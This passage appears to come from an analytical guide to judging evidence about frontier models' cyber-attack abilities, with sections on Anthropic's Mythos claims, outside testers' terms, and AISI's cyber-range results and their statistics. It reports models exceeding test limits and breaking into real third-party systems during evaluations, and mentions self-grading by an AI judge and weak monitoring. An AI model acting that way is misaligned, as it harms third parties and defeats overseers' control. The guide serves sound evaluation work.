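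The post contains 15 hashes, at least two of which concern the same flaw, so they cover a tiny share of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic claims. Two hashes cover exploits for web browsers, which is too few to establish a claim about every major browser. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the deadline for disclosure was 20 August. An outsider can ask about any hash that Anthropic has not replaced, though some may be late because Anthropic reported the flaw after 7 April.

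Patches and CVE entries show that people outside Anthropic agree a flaw exists, as when FreeBSD's maintainers fix a flaw and give it a CVE number. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and a critical flaw in a cryptography library became public on the day of the launch. A patch does not show that an AI model found the flaw unaided, or that anyone could build an attack on it. Patch counts also understate the number of flaws found at first, because maintainers take time to fix them.

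The third check is a review of severity ratings by security contractors, whom Anthropic hired to examine reports by hand before it sent them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports and were within one level of it in 98%. If the 198 were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between about 84% and 93%. That would support Anthropic's extrapolation to more than 1,000 further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

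The sample was probably not random, though, because Anthropic's process sends the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers first, and those may be easier or harder to rate than the rest. The contractors also worked for Anthropic, and if they saw the model's rating before choosing their own, it could have influenced them. Their agreement is decent evidence that the reviewed reports were not mostly junk, but weaker evidence about the thousands they had not reached, especially those about logic errors such as a faulty login check. A standard tool can confirm almost automatically that a crash from a memory error is real, but no such tool exists for logic errors.

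### A checklist for developers' evidence

The same questions are worth asking of any developer's document:

- How many attempts did the developer make? The Firefox test has a clear denominator of 250. The browser exploits have none.
- What did each success cost, including the failures? The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding that flaw is better put at up to $20,000, which also bought several dozen lesser findings. Neither figure appears to include the wages of the people who checked the results.
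- Where did people help? Mythos Preview found the initial browser flaws and combined them by itself. Staff then worked with it to build the most severe attack, in which visiting a web page gives the attacker control of the operating system's kernel.
- What harness and settings did the model use? Anthropic ran the system card's tests at default effort with extended thinking off, though it gave the model a separate tool for reasoning between steps. More effort might have produced higher scores.
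- Did the comparison model get the same budget? Both did on CyberGym, with one attempt per task. The zero-day searches have no comparison of this kind.
- Who selected the examples, and from what? Anthropic picked its two Linux exploits as the best demonstrations. But it could discuss only zero-days that already had fixes, and it described those exploits as the simplest it had. Selection can make a model look weaker as well as stronger.
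- Which version did the testers use? Anthropic's own tests used the final checkpoint unless it stated otherwise, while the outside testers in the card's cyber section had an early one.

A missing answer limits what a result can contribute to an estimate, but it doesn't make the result false. For example, the FreeBSD exploit shows that $C$ is above zero for a serious remote attack on real software, but without a count of failures, a reader can't tell whether $C$ is 1% or 50%.

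### Was the launch marketing?

Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. Calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising for its developer, and Anthropic planned to sell models of the same class later. Three features of the April documents added to the suspicion: the short cyber section, the disabled protections in the Firefox test, and the use of flaws that an earlier model had found.

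The cyber section is short, at about seven of the card's 244 pages by the count in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its length shows little, because most of the technical evidence is in the red team's post, which came out the same day. The lack of detail on unfixed flaws is a bigger gap, though Anthropic had a good reason for it.

The other two complaints are accurate, and Anthropic disclosed both facts. The test ran without the sandbox, so the Firefox score isn't a success rate against real users. It also started from Opus 4.6's crashes, so it didn't measure whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws. Neither point undermines the narrower claim that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into exploits. The dependence on two flaws is a stronger objection, because it means the headline figure overstates how widely that skill applied.

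Anthropic's defenders can reply that it gave up revenue by withholding its best model. This is some evidence in its favor, but the loss was limited because Anthropic kept selling its other models, charged partners for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, and released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. A company might accept a loss of that size for the publicity alone.

The blogger thezvi argued more convincingly in *Claude Mythos* that a bluff would quickly have backfired, because Anthropic had identified numerous real bugs and won the cooperation of the world's biggest technology and security firms. This makes outright fabrication very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against exaggeration, because partners gain little from criticising the model in public.

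The best test is a later Anthropic experiment, which Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June. It covered 18 Firefox security patches and 21 bugs in the Windows kernel. Mythos built working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches. It crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 kernel bugs and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Two unusually easy flaws can hardly explain eight successes across 18 patches, so the experiment partly answers the strongest objection to the April test, although it is still the developer's own evidence.

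Outsiders have supported the general picture. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's testers at AISI, found a step up over earlier models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, called the kind of results Anthropic described "real". But AISLE also questioned how much they depended on Mythos by retesting the showcased flaws on isolated code.

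The launch claims were probably good marketing and also largely true. An estimator should accept that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, treat its advantage in discovery as smaller and less certain, and give little weight to the 72% figure on its own.

### What later system cards kept and dropped

Readers can follow some tests over time in Anthropic's later system cards. The June results come from the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the September results from the *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions. The April column also includes the red team's crash test.

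| Test | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100% | Dropped | Not reported |
| CyberGym | 83% | 83.8% | Dropped |
| Firefox, full exploits | 181 of 250 | 221 of 250 | 245 of 250 |
| Firefox without the two easiest flaws | 4.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete control | 10 of about 7,000 | 13 of about 830 | 17 of about 830 |
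| ExploitBench, average steps completed out of 16 | Not reported | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| ExploitGym | Not reported | Not reported | Added |
| Outside test of cyber ability | Yes, tester unnamed | Yes, by AISI | None in the cyber section |

Anthropic had good reason to drop Cybench and CyberGym, since both were largely saturated. Dropping the harder Firefox test is more regrettable. That test excluded the two easiest flaws and left plenty of room for improvement, while the version Anthropic kept is now nearly saturated, at 98%. A reader can't tell from the later cards whether Mythos 5 and 5.1 exploit a wider range of flaws or just the same two more reliably.

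The OSS-Fuzz rows are easy to misread because the test changed between April and June. In April, Mythos Preview crashed less than a tenth of the 7,000 targets. For the June card, Anthropic used about 830 entry points where it already knew that some input caused a crash, and the same model crashed 76.7% of them. Mythos 5's 13 complete takeovers should therefore be compared with Mythos Preview's 12 on the same 830 entry points.

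The later cards improve on the first in some ways. Anthropic states clearly that it ran the cyber tests with safeguards off, which is necessary for estimating the model's ability. ExploitBench covers enough separate flaws that two easy ones can't dominate the result. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. ExploitGym is broader, with 869 real vulnerabilities, including 186 in the Linux kernel, and time limits of two and six hours. One weakness of ExploitGym is that an AI judge decides whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model that had written the exploit.

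In the September cyber section, outside testers tried to break Fable 5.1's safeguards, but none of them measured what Mythos 5.1 could do without those safeguards. The section's only evidence of the model's underlying cyber ability therefore comes from its developer, Anthropic, which judged that the model was getting closer to the higher of the company's two cyber risk tiers.

Anthropic's product page gives Mythos 5.2's scores on two tests that were not in the earlier cyber sections. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, compared with 61.7% and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The page also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from its own set of tasks, so the figures don't show which company's model is stronger. Comparisons among Anthropic's own models are more reliable. With safeguards off,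 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and 81.3%, ahead of Mythos 5.1 on both tests.

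## Finding out who tested the model and on what terms

Anyone who wants evidence beyond the developer's claims about a restricted model has to find out who else tested it, which version they used, and how free they were to publish unfavorable results. "External testing" can mean testing by a government team with its own cyber ranges or by a contractor whose results appear as a paragraph in the developer's document.

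### Seven questions about an outside test

- Which checkpoint did the tester use? In its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI stated that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The developer may also have something stronger in-house. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal model that, in mid-July, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.
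- Were the safeguards on or off? A test with them off helps to estimate $C$ in the threat expression, while a test with them on mostly helps to estimate $N$.
- How long did the tester have? Elicitation takes practice, and a team that has had a new model for a few days may not get its best performance.
- What was the token budget? A cap can hide some of a model's ability, as it probably did on AISI's ranges.
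- Who chose the tasks? A developer that picks them can leave out those on which its model would do alarmingly well.
- Who paid? A contractor that wants repeat business has a reason to be agreeable. Free access can create a milder dependence.
- Who could edit, delay or block the report? The right matters even if the developer never uses it, because a tester who knows about it may write more cautiously.

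An early checkpoint, active safeguards, a short test and a small budget all tend to make a model look weaker than it is. An alarming result under those conditions therefore deserves nearly full weight, and a reassuring one deserves little. Task choice, payment and editing rights can distort a result in either direction.

### Government testers

AISI does well on most of these questions. It has its own tests, the British government funds it, and it can test with safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the terms of one test, in which Mythos 5 attempted a capture-the-flag task in a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on public models, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 exceeded the test's limits and took actions that affected real people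 and organisations.

AISI published an account of this on 4 August, although it reflected badly on Anthropic's model and on AISI's own precautions. That is decent evidence that AISI can publish unwelcome findings. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and had resumed most of them by October. Internet access, which lets a model look things up, is no longer standard in its cyber tests, so later scores may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

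AISI's main weakness is that it depends on the developer to supply the model.

CAISI is less able than AISI to inform outsiders because it was reportedly told in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The public learned of its verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which gave few details that readers could check. CAISI may still have seen more of the newest restricted models than AISI has.

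### The autumn dispute over AISI's access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

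On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

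That explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless the policy was new or American testers had previously finished early enough for AISI to follow them. It is also unclear whether the policy explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict access to that model, whereas Kelly relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit it.

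On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and would again let American developers give AISI early access. The Straits Times ran Reuters' version of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which said neither company had an immediate comment. Butcher adds that the reversal followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and also covered Google DeepMind's models. The information about each step of the dispute comes largely from one newspaper, so the outline is more reliable than the details.

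It is harder to establish what AISI has received since. AISI published a further report on the Mythos 5 incident on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's, but it had tested that model months earlier. Neither Butcher nor the Reuters story names a new model that AISI tested afterwards. Mythos 5.2 came out in November, a month after the reported reversal, and would have been AISI's first chance to resume early testing of the Mythos line. The October reports don't establish that a test took place, so the place to look for AISI's name is the documentation for Mythos 5.2.

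There are published government results on cyber ability for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but because of the dispute there are none for Mythos 5.1. An estimate for Mythos 5.1 has to extrapolate from the earlier results or rely on Anthropic.

### Contracted firms

Developers also hire private firms such as Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs. OpenAI named Pattern Labs as one of its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute survey. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI says that independent laboratories do open-ended testing using their own methods, and that the subjects they assessed for GPT-5 included offensive cybersecurity.

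That is a good answer on who chose the tasks, but OpenAI's answer on publication is weaker. It told the survey that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview didn't name its outside cyber tester, so readers couldn't even look up the tester's other clients.

A contractor may also build the test without controlling its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into third parties' real systems during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

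Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but one faulty test went unnoticed for about seven months. A score is hard to interpret if the test environment does not match its description, no matter who built the environment.

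### Embedded assessors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasons for embedding assessors in the company. Publishing some evidence about risk would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so Anthropic shows it to outsiders, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

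OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their overseers; Transluce, which builds tools for analysing AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

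The details of two OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these pilots with METR's new access at Anthropic and with an earlier METR project there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the earlier project was staffed.

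| Arrangement | People and time | Scope | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Six people | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | Narrow redactions, no veto |
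| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | Redactions and requests for delay |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also considered the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

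By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that agreement, readers of an inconclusive report might never learn why it was inconclusive.

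Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its project on research speed, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public looks broader than the "narrow" redactions in the October terms, perhaps because the project started two months before Anthropic announced those terms. Redactions to cyber evidence could easily be as heavy, since the details might help attackers as well as competitors.

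Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verdicts published without evidence are a poor basis for safety standards. No settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement that nobody else can examine. This is less of a problem for cyber tests, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But estimating the real threat from test results still takes a lot of judgement.

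Others doubt the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens. Gyges is right that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. But for an outside estimator, it matters more whether METR will publish criticism, and it has done so repeatedly.

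None of the scopes in the table specifically covers how well a model can attack a network, though METR's access at Anthropic might allow such a study. An assessor assigned to do one could look up how many attempts failed in producing the browser exploits that Anthropic showcased in April, how much its staff helped, and how well Mythos 5.1 does on Firefox without the two easiest flaws.

### What a reviewer with unpublished material can add

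METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example of what unpublished material can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Cyber misuse, where a person directs a model to attack someone, is a different subject and is not among the risk report's three main threats, which are misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The review therefore does not assess how well Mythos finds or exploits flaws.

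The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its feedback. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic maintained. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

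Two reviews of automated research followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

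In each case METR accepted the main conclusion but found weaker support for it, or a smaller margin, than Anthropic's public account implied. Three reviews on other subjects are weak evidence about cyber claims, but they suggest that the right response for a reader without access is more to widen the uncertainty around a developer's cyber claims than to shift the central estimate.

### The EU's power to demand access

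Most of the arrangements above depend on the developer's consent. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had firmer powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Riegler and colleagues explain that, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model (including by requesting access) and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The AI Act also allows it to fine developers that refuse.

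There is no public sign yet that the Commission has used these powers to test a Mythos model or one of OpenAI's cyber models, though it could have asked for documents without announcing it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly has access, but through Project Glasswing and on Anthropic's terms rather than under these powers. For now, the powers don't help estimate $C$. They could help a great deal if the AI Office tests a restricted model and publishes even a summary.

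### How to read silence

If nobody has published an outside test of a model, there may not have been one. The press reported, for example, that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Outsiders may also have tested the model in secret, as the American organisations that reportedly received Mythos 5.1 may have done. Or the results may be late, because the developer asked for a delay or the tester is waiting for software makers to fix the flaws the model found.

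A simple calculation shows how much silence should change an estimate. Let $t$ be the chance that a test took place. Let $p_r$ be the chance that, after a test with result $r$, the tester would have published by now. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid r) = 1 - t\,p_r$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers publish 80% of reassuring results but only 40% of alarming ones, because alarming results are more sensitive. If there is a 50% chance that a test took place, the chance of seeing no published result is 60% for a model that would give a reassuring result and 80% for one that would give an alarming result. Someone who started out thinking both equally likely should now put the alarming result at about 57%, only slightly above the original 50%.

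The same silence is much more worrying if a test certainly took place. The chance of silence is 20% after a reassuring result and 60% after an alarming one, so the estimate rises from 50% to 75%. Any confirmation that a test happened, even without a score, is therefore worth searching for in system cards, officials' statements and testers' own websites.

If a tester is barred from publishing anything, as CAISI reportedly was after June's instruction, then $p_r$ is zero for every result, so the lack of a report is no evidence either way.

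## Interpreting government cyber tests

AISI has published the main public measurements of Mythos Preview that come from neither Anthropic nor its partners. They help to estimate $C$, the chance that a model does the technical work an attack requires. But a result like "3 out of 10" can't be used in an estimate without adjustment. It comes from one version of the model, working with a limited budget against an undefended network, and luck can greatly affect a result based on only ten attempts.

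### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's older test is a set of capture-the-flag tasks. By spring 2026 the set had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography and exploit development. A model attempts each task several times, and AISI reports its average success rate at each level.

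Each of these tasks covers only a small piece of an attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public puzzles and then built its own ranges. The puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A range can combine several operating systems in a realistic network, and the model has to work out which steps to take as well as carry them out.

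AISI used two ranges in the spring. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, from an initial survey to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could get in from outside.

### The April test of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model had solved a task at that level before April 2025. AISI gave each model five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run at the practitioner and expert levels and up to 2.5 million at the two easier levels.

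The easier levels barely separated the leading models, so those results alone would make Mythos Preview look unexceptional. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of apprentice tasks, but that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 did about as well.

The Last Ones separated them better. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps and never finishing. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so comparing them is fair. Several older models had only five runs at that budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o were limited to 10 million tokens, which may account for part of their gap to Mythos Preview.

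If three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three complete runs. This may be because the network has a difficult stage near the middle, and a model that gets past it can usually finish.

AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems without human help once given access to the network. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

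### The comparison with GPT-5.5

On 30 April AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. The Decoder reported that the two models were on par. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

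Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6% in a few weeks. AISI more likely changed the set of tasks or ran them again than tested a better checkpoint, because the score went down and AISI did not report results from a newer checkpoint until May. The difference is small either way. If there were 20 expert tasks with five runs each, for example, the two scores would differ by only four or five successes in 100 attempts. The 68.6% figure is better for comparison with GPT-5.5 because AISI reported it together with GPT-5.5's score.

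A gap of 2.8 percentage points on the puzzles and a gap of one run on the range don't show whether one model was stronger or the two were equal. With so few range runs, GPT-5.5's true success rate could have been 10% and Mythos Preview's 50%, or the other way round. Axios' headline was a reasonable best guess based on little evidence.

AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not confined to one company's models is safer, because it requires only that GPT-5.5 could complete the range at all. Two successes are enough to show that.

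### Two checkpoints with one name

Two weeks later, on 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* changed the comparison by reporting results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones had also risen from two successes to three, and it isn't clear why. AISI's text refers to GPT-5.5, but a caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the OpenAI model on AISI's chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for selected defenders. The extra success may have come from a different version of the model or from a new set of runs.

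By mid-May, someone could cite AISI to support very different views of how the two companies compared. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 3 successes to 2 in the April results and by 6 to 3 in the May results. Combining the April figure for Mythos with the May figure for GPT-5.5 gave a tie, while the opposite combination gave Mythos three times as many successes. Each number was correct, but "Mythos Preview" referred to two different sets of parameters.

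AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) than the one from April, and it pointed out that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new release. Some press coverage made this less clear. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". A reader could easily take this to mean that the April model had learned something or that AISI had underrated it, although Shah later quoted AISI on the newer checkpoint.

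The relevant checkpoint for a threat estimate is the one an attacker might obtain. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also given its partners the newer checkpoint, so an attacker who stole a partner's access in late May would probably have had the model that scored 6 out of 10. By then the April results were out of date for estimating the threat, though they still help show how quickly the model changed.

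### How much ten runs can show

Going from 3 successes to 6 sounds like a doubling of ability. To see how much of it could be luck, suppose that a checkpoint has some fixed chance $p$ of finishing the range in any one run, and that the runs are independent. An exact 95% interval contains the values of $p$ that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the value of $p$ at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

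$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025$$

The lower limit is about 7%. The upper limit is about 65%, the value at which 3 or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for each range result, including those from the newer Zero Energy range, which AISI first reported in December.

| Model | Range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
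| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, April report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
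| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap between 26% and 65%. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference is due to chance, so it is better to compare the two results directly.

Fisher's exact test does this. The two checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 runs. If the checkpoints were equally good, those successes would fall at random among the runs, and the test calculates how often the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6. That would happen about 37% of the time ($p \approx 0.37$, where $p$ is the p-value, not the success rate), so a difference of this size would be quite ordinary even if nothing had improved. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to bring the p-value below the conventional 0.05.

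If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need a little over 40 runs of each checkpoint to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI could have learned more from the same ten runs by comparing the number of steps completed, since a run counts as zero in the success rate whether it fails at step 2 or step 31.

The Cooling Tower results make a real improvement more likely. The first checkpoint never completed that range. If AISI made ten attempts in April, as it did in May, the difference on Cooling Tower alone gives $p \approx 0.21$. An exact test that combines the two ranges, comparing the checkpoints separately on each, gives about 0.07. That is only moderate evidence, but later checkpoints of a model are usually better than earlier ones, and the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges. It was therefore probably stronger, though the size of the improvement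 is much less certain.

The second range also tests whether the model's success carries over to a different network, which extra runs on the first could not do. All ten runs on The Last Ones were attempts at the same network, so the interval covers only the luck involved in repeating that attempt. A model might do well because the layout happens to suit it. Success on Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment, makes this explanation less likely. It also shows that the model can get beyond Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections, where the first checkpoint got stuck in April, leaving its ability on the rest of the range unmeasured.

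Two networks are still a very small sample of the world's networks, so the 74% in the table's last row can't be taken as a minimum success rate against companies in general.

Some decisions don't depend on the exact success rate, because the difference between 30% and 60% matters little to an attacker who can try again. At 30% per run, five independent runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, they give about 30%. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, which is true in AISI's ranges but often false elsewhere.

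### The Zero Energy range

By July, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the strongest closed models. AISI had been building harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest one.

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the accompanying technical report, describes how the network's designers considered the likely threats and put the design through a security review. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it.

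A model facing a planted attack route knows, or can guess, that a solution exists. On Zero Energy, the model had to find weaknesses that the builders had missed, which is closer to what an attacker faces. The builders can also learn about their own defences from a success.

Three OpenAI models attempted it:

| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
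| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | None | None |

An infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom end of the model's interval from 72% to 62%, which makes little practical difference. The gap in results between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints, is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation, provided Sol had more than a few attempts. However, AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

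Most headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The medians are better for an estimate, because the fastest of twelve runs partly reflects luck. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that building a test is a different task from passing it. A useful comparison would be the time a skilled human team needs to break into Zero Energy.

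How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast they did it. AISI said that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until next year, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

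Several conditions limit what follows from the result:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public models.
- The network had automated security controls, but no people watching for an intruder and responding.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already has a foothold.
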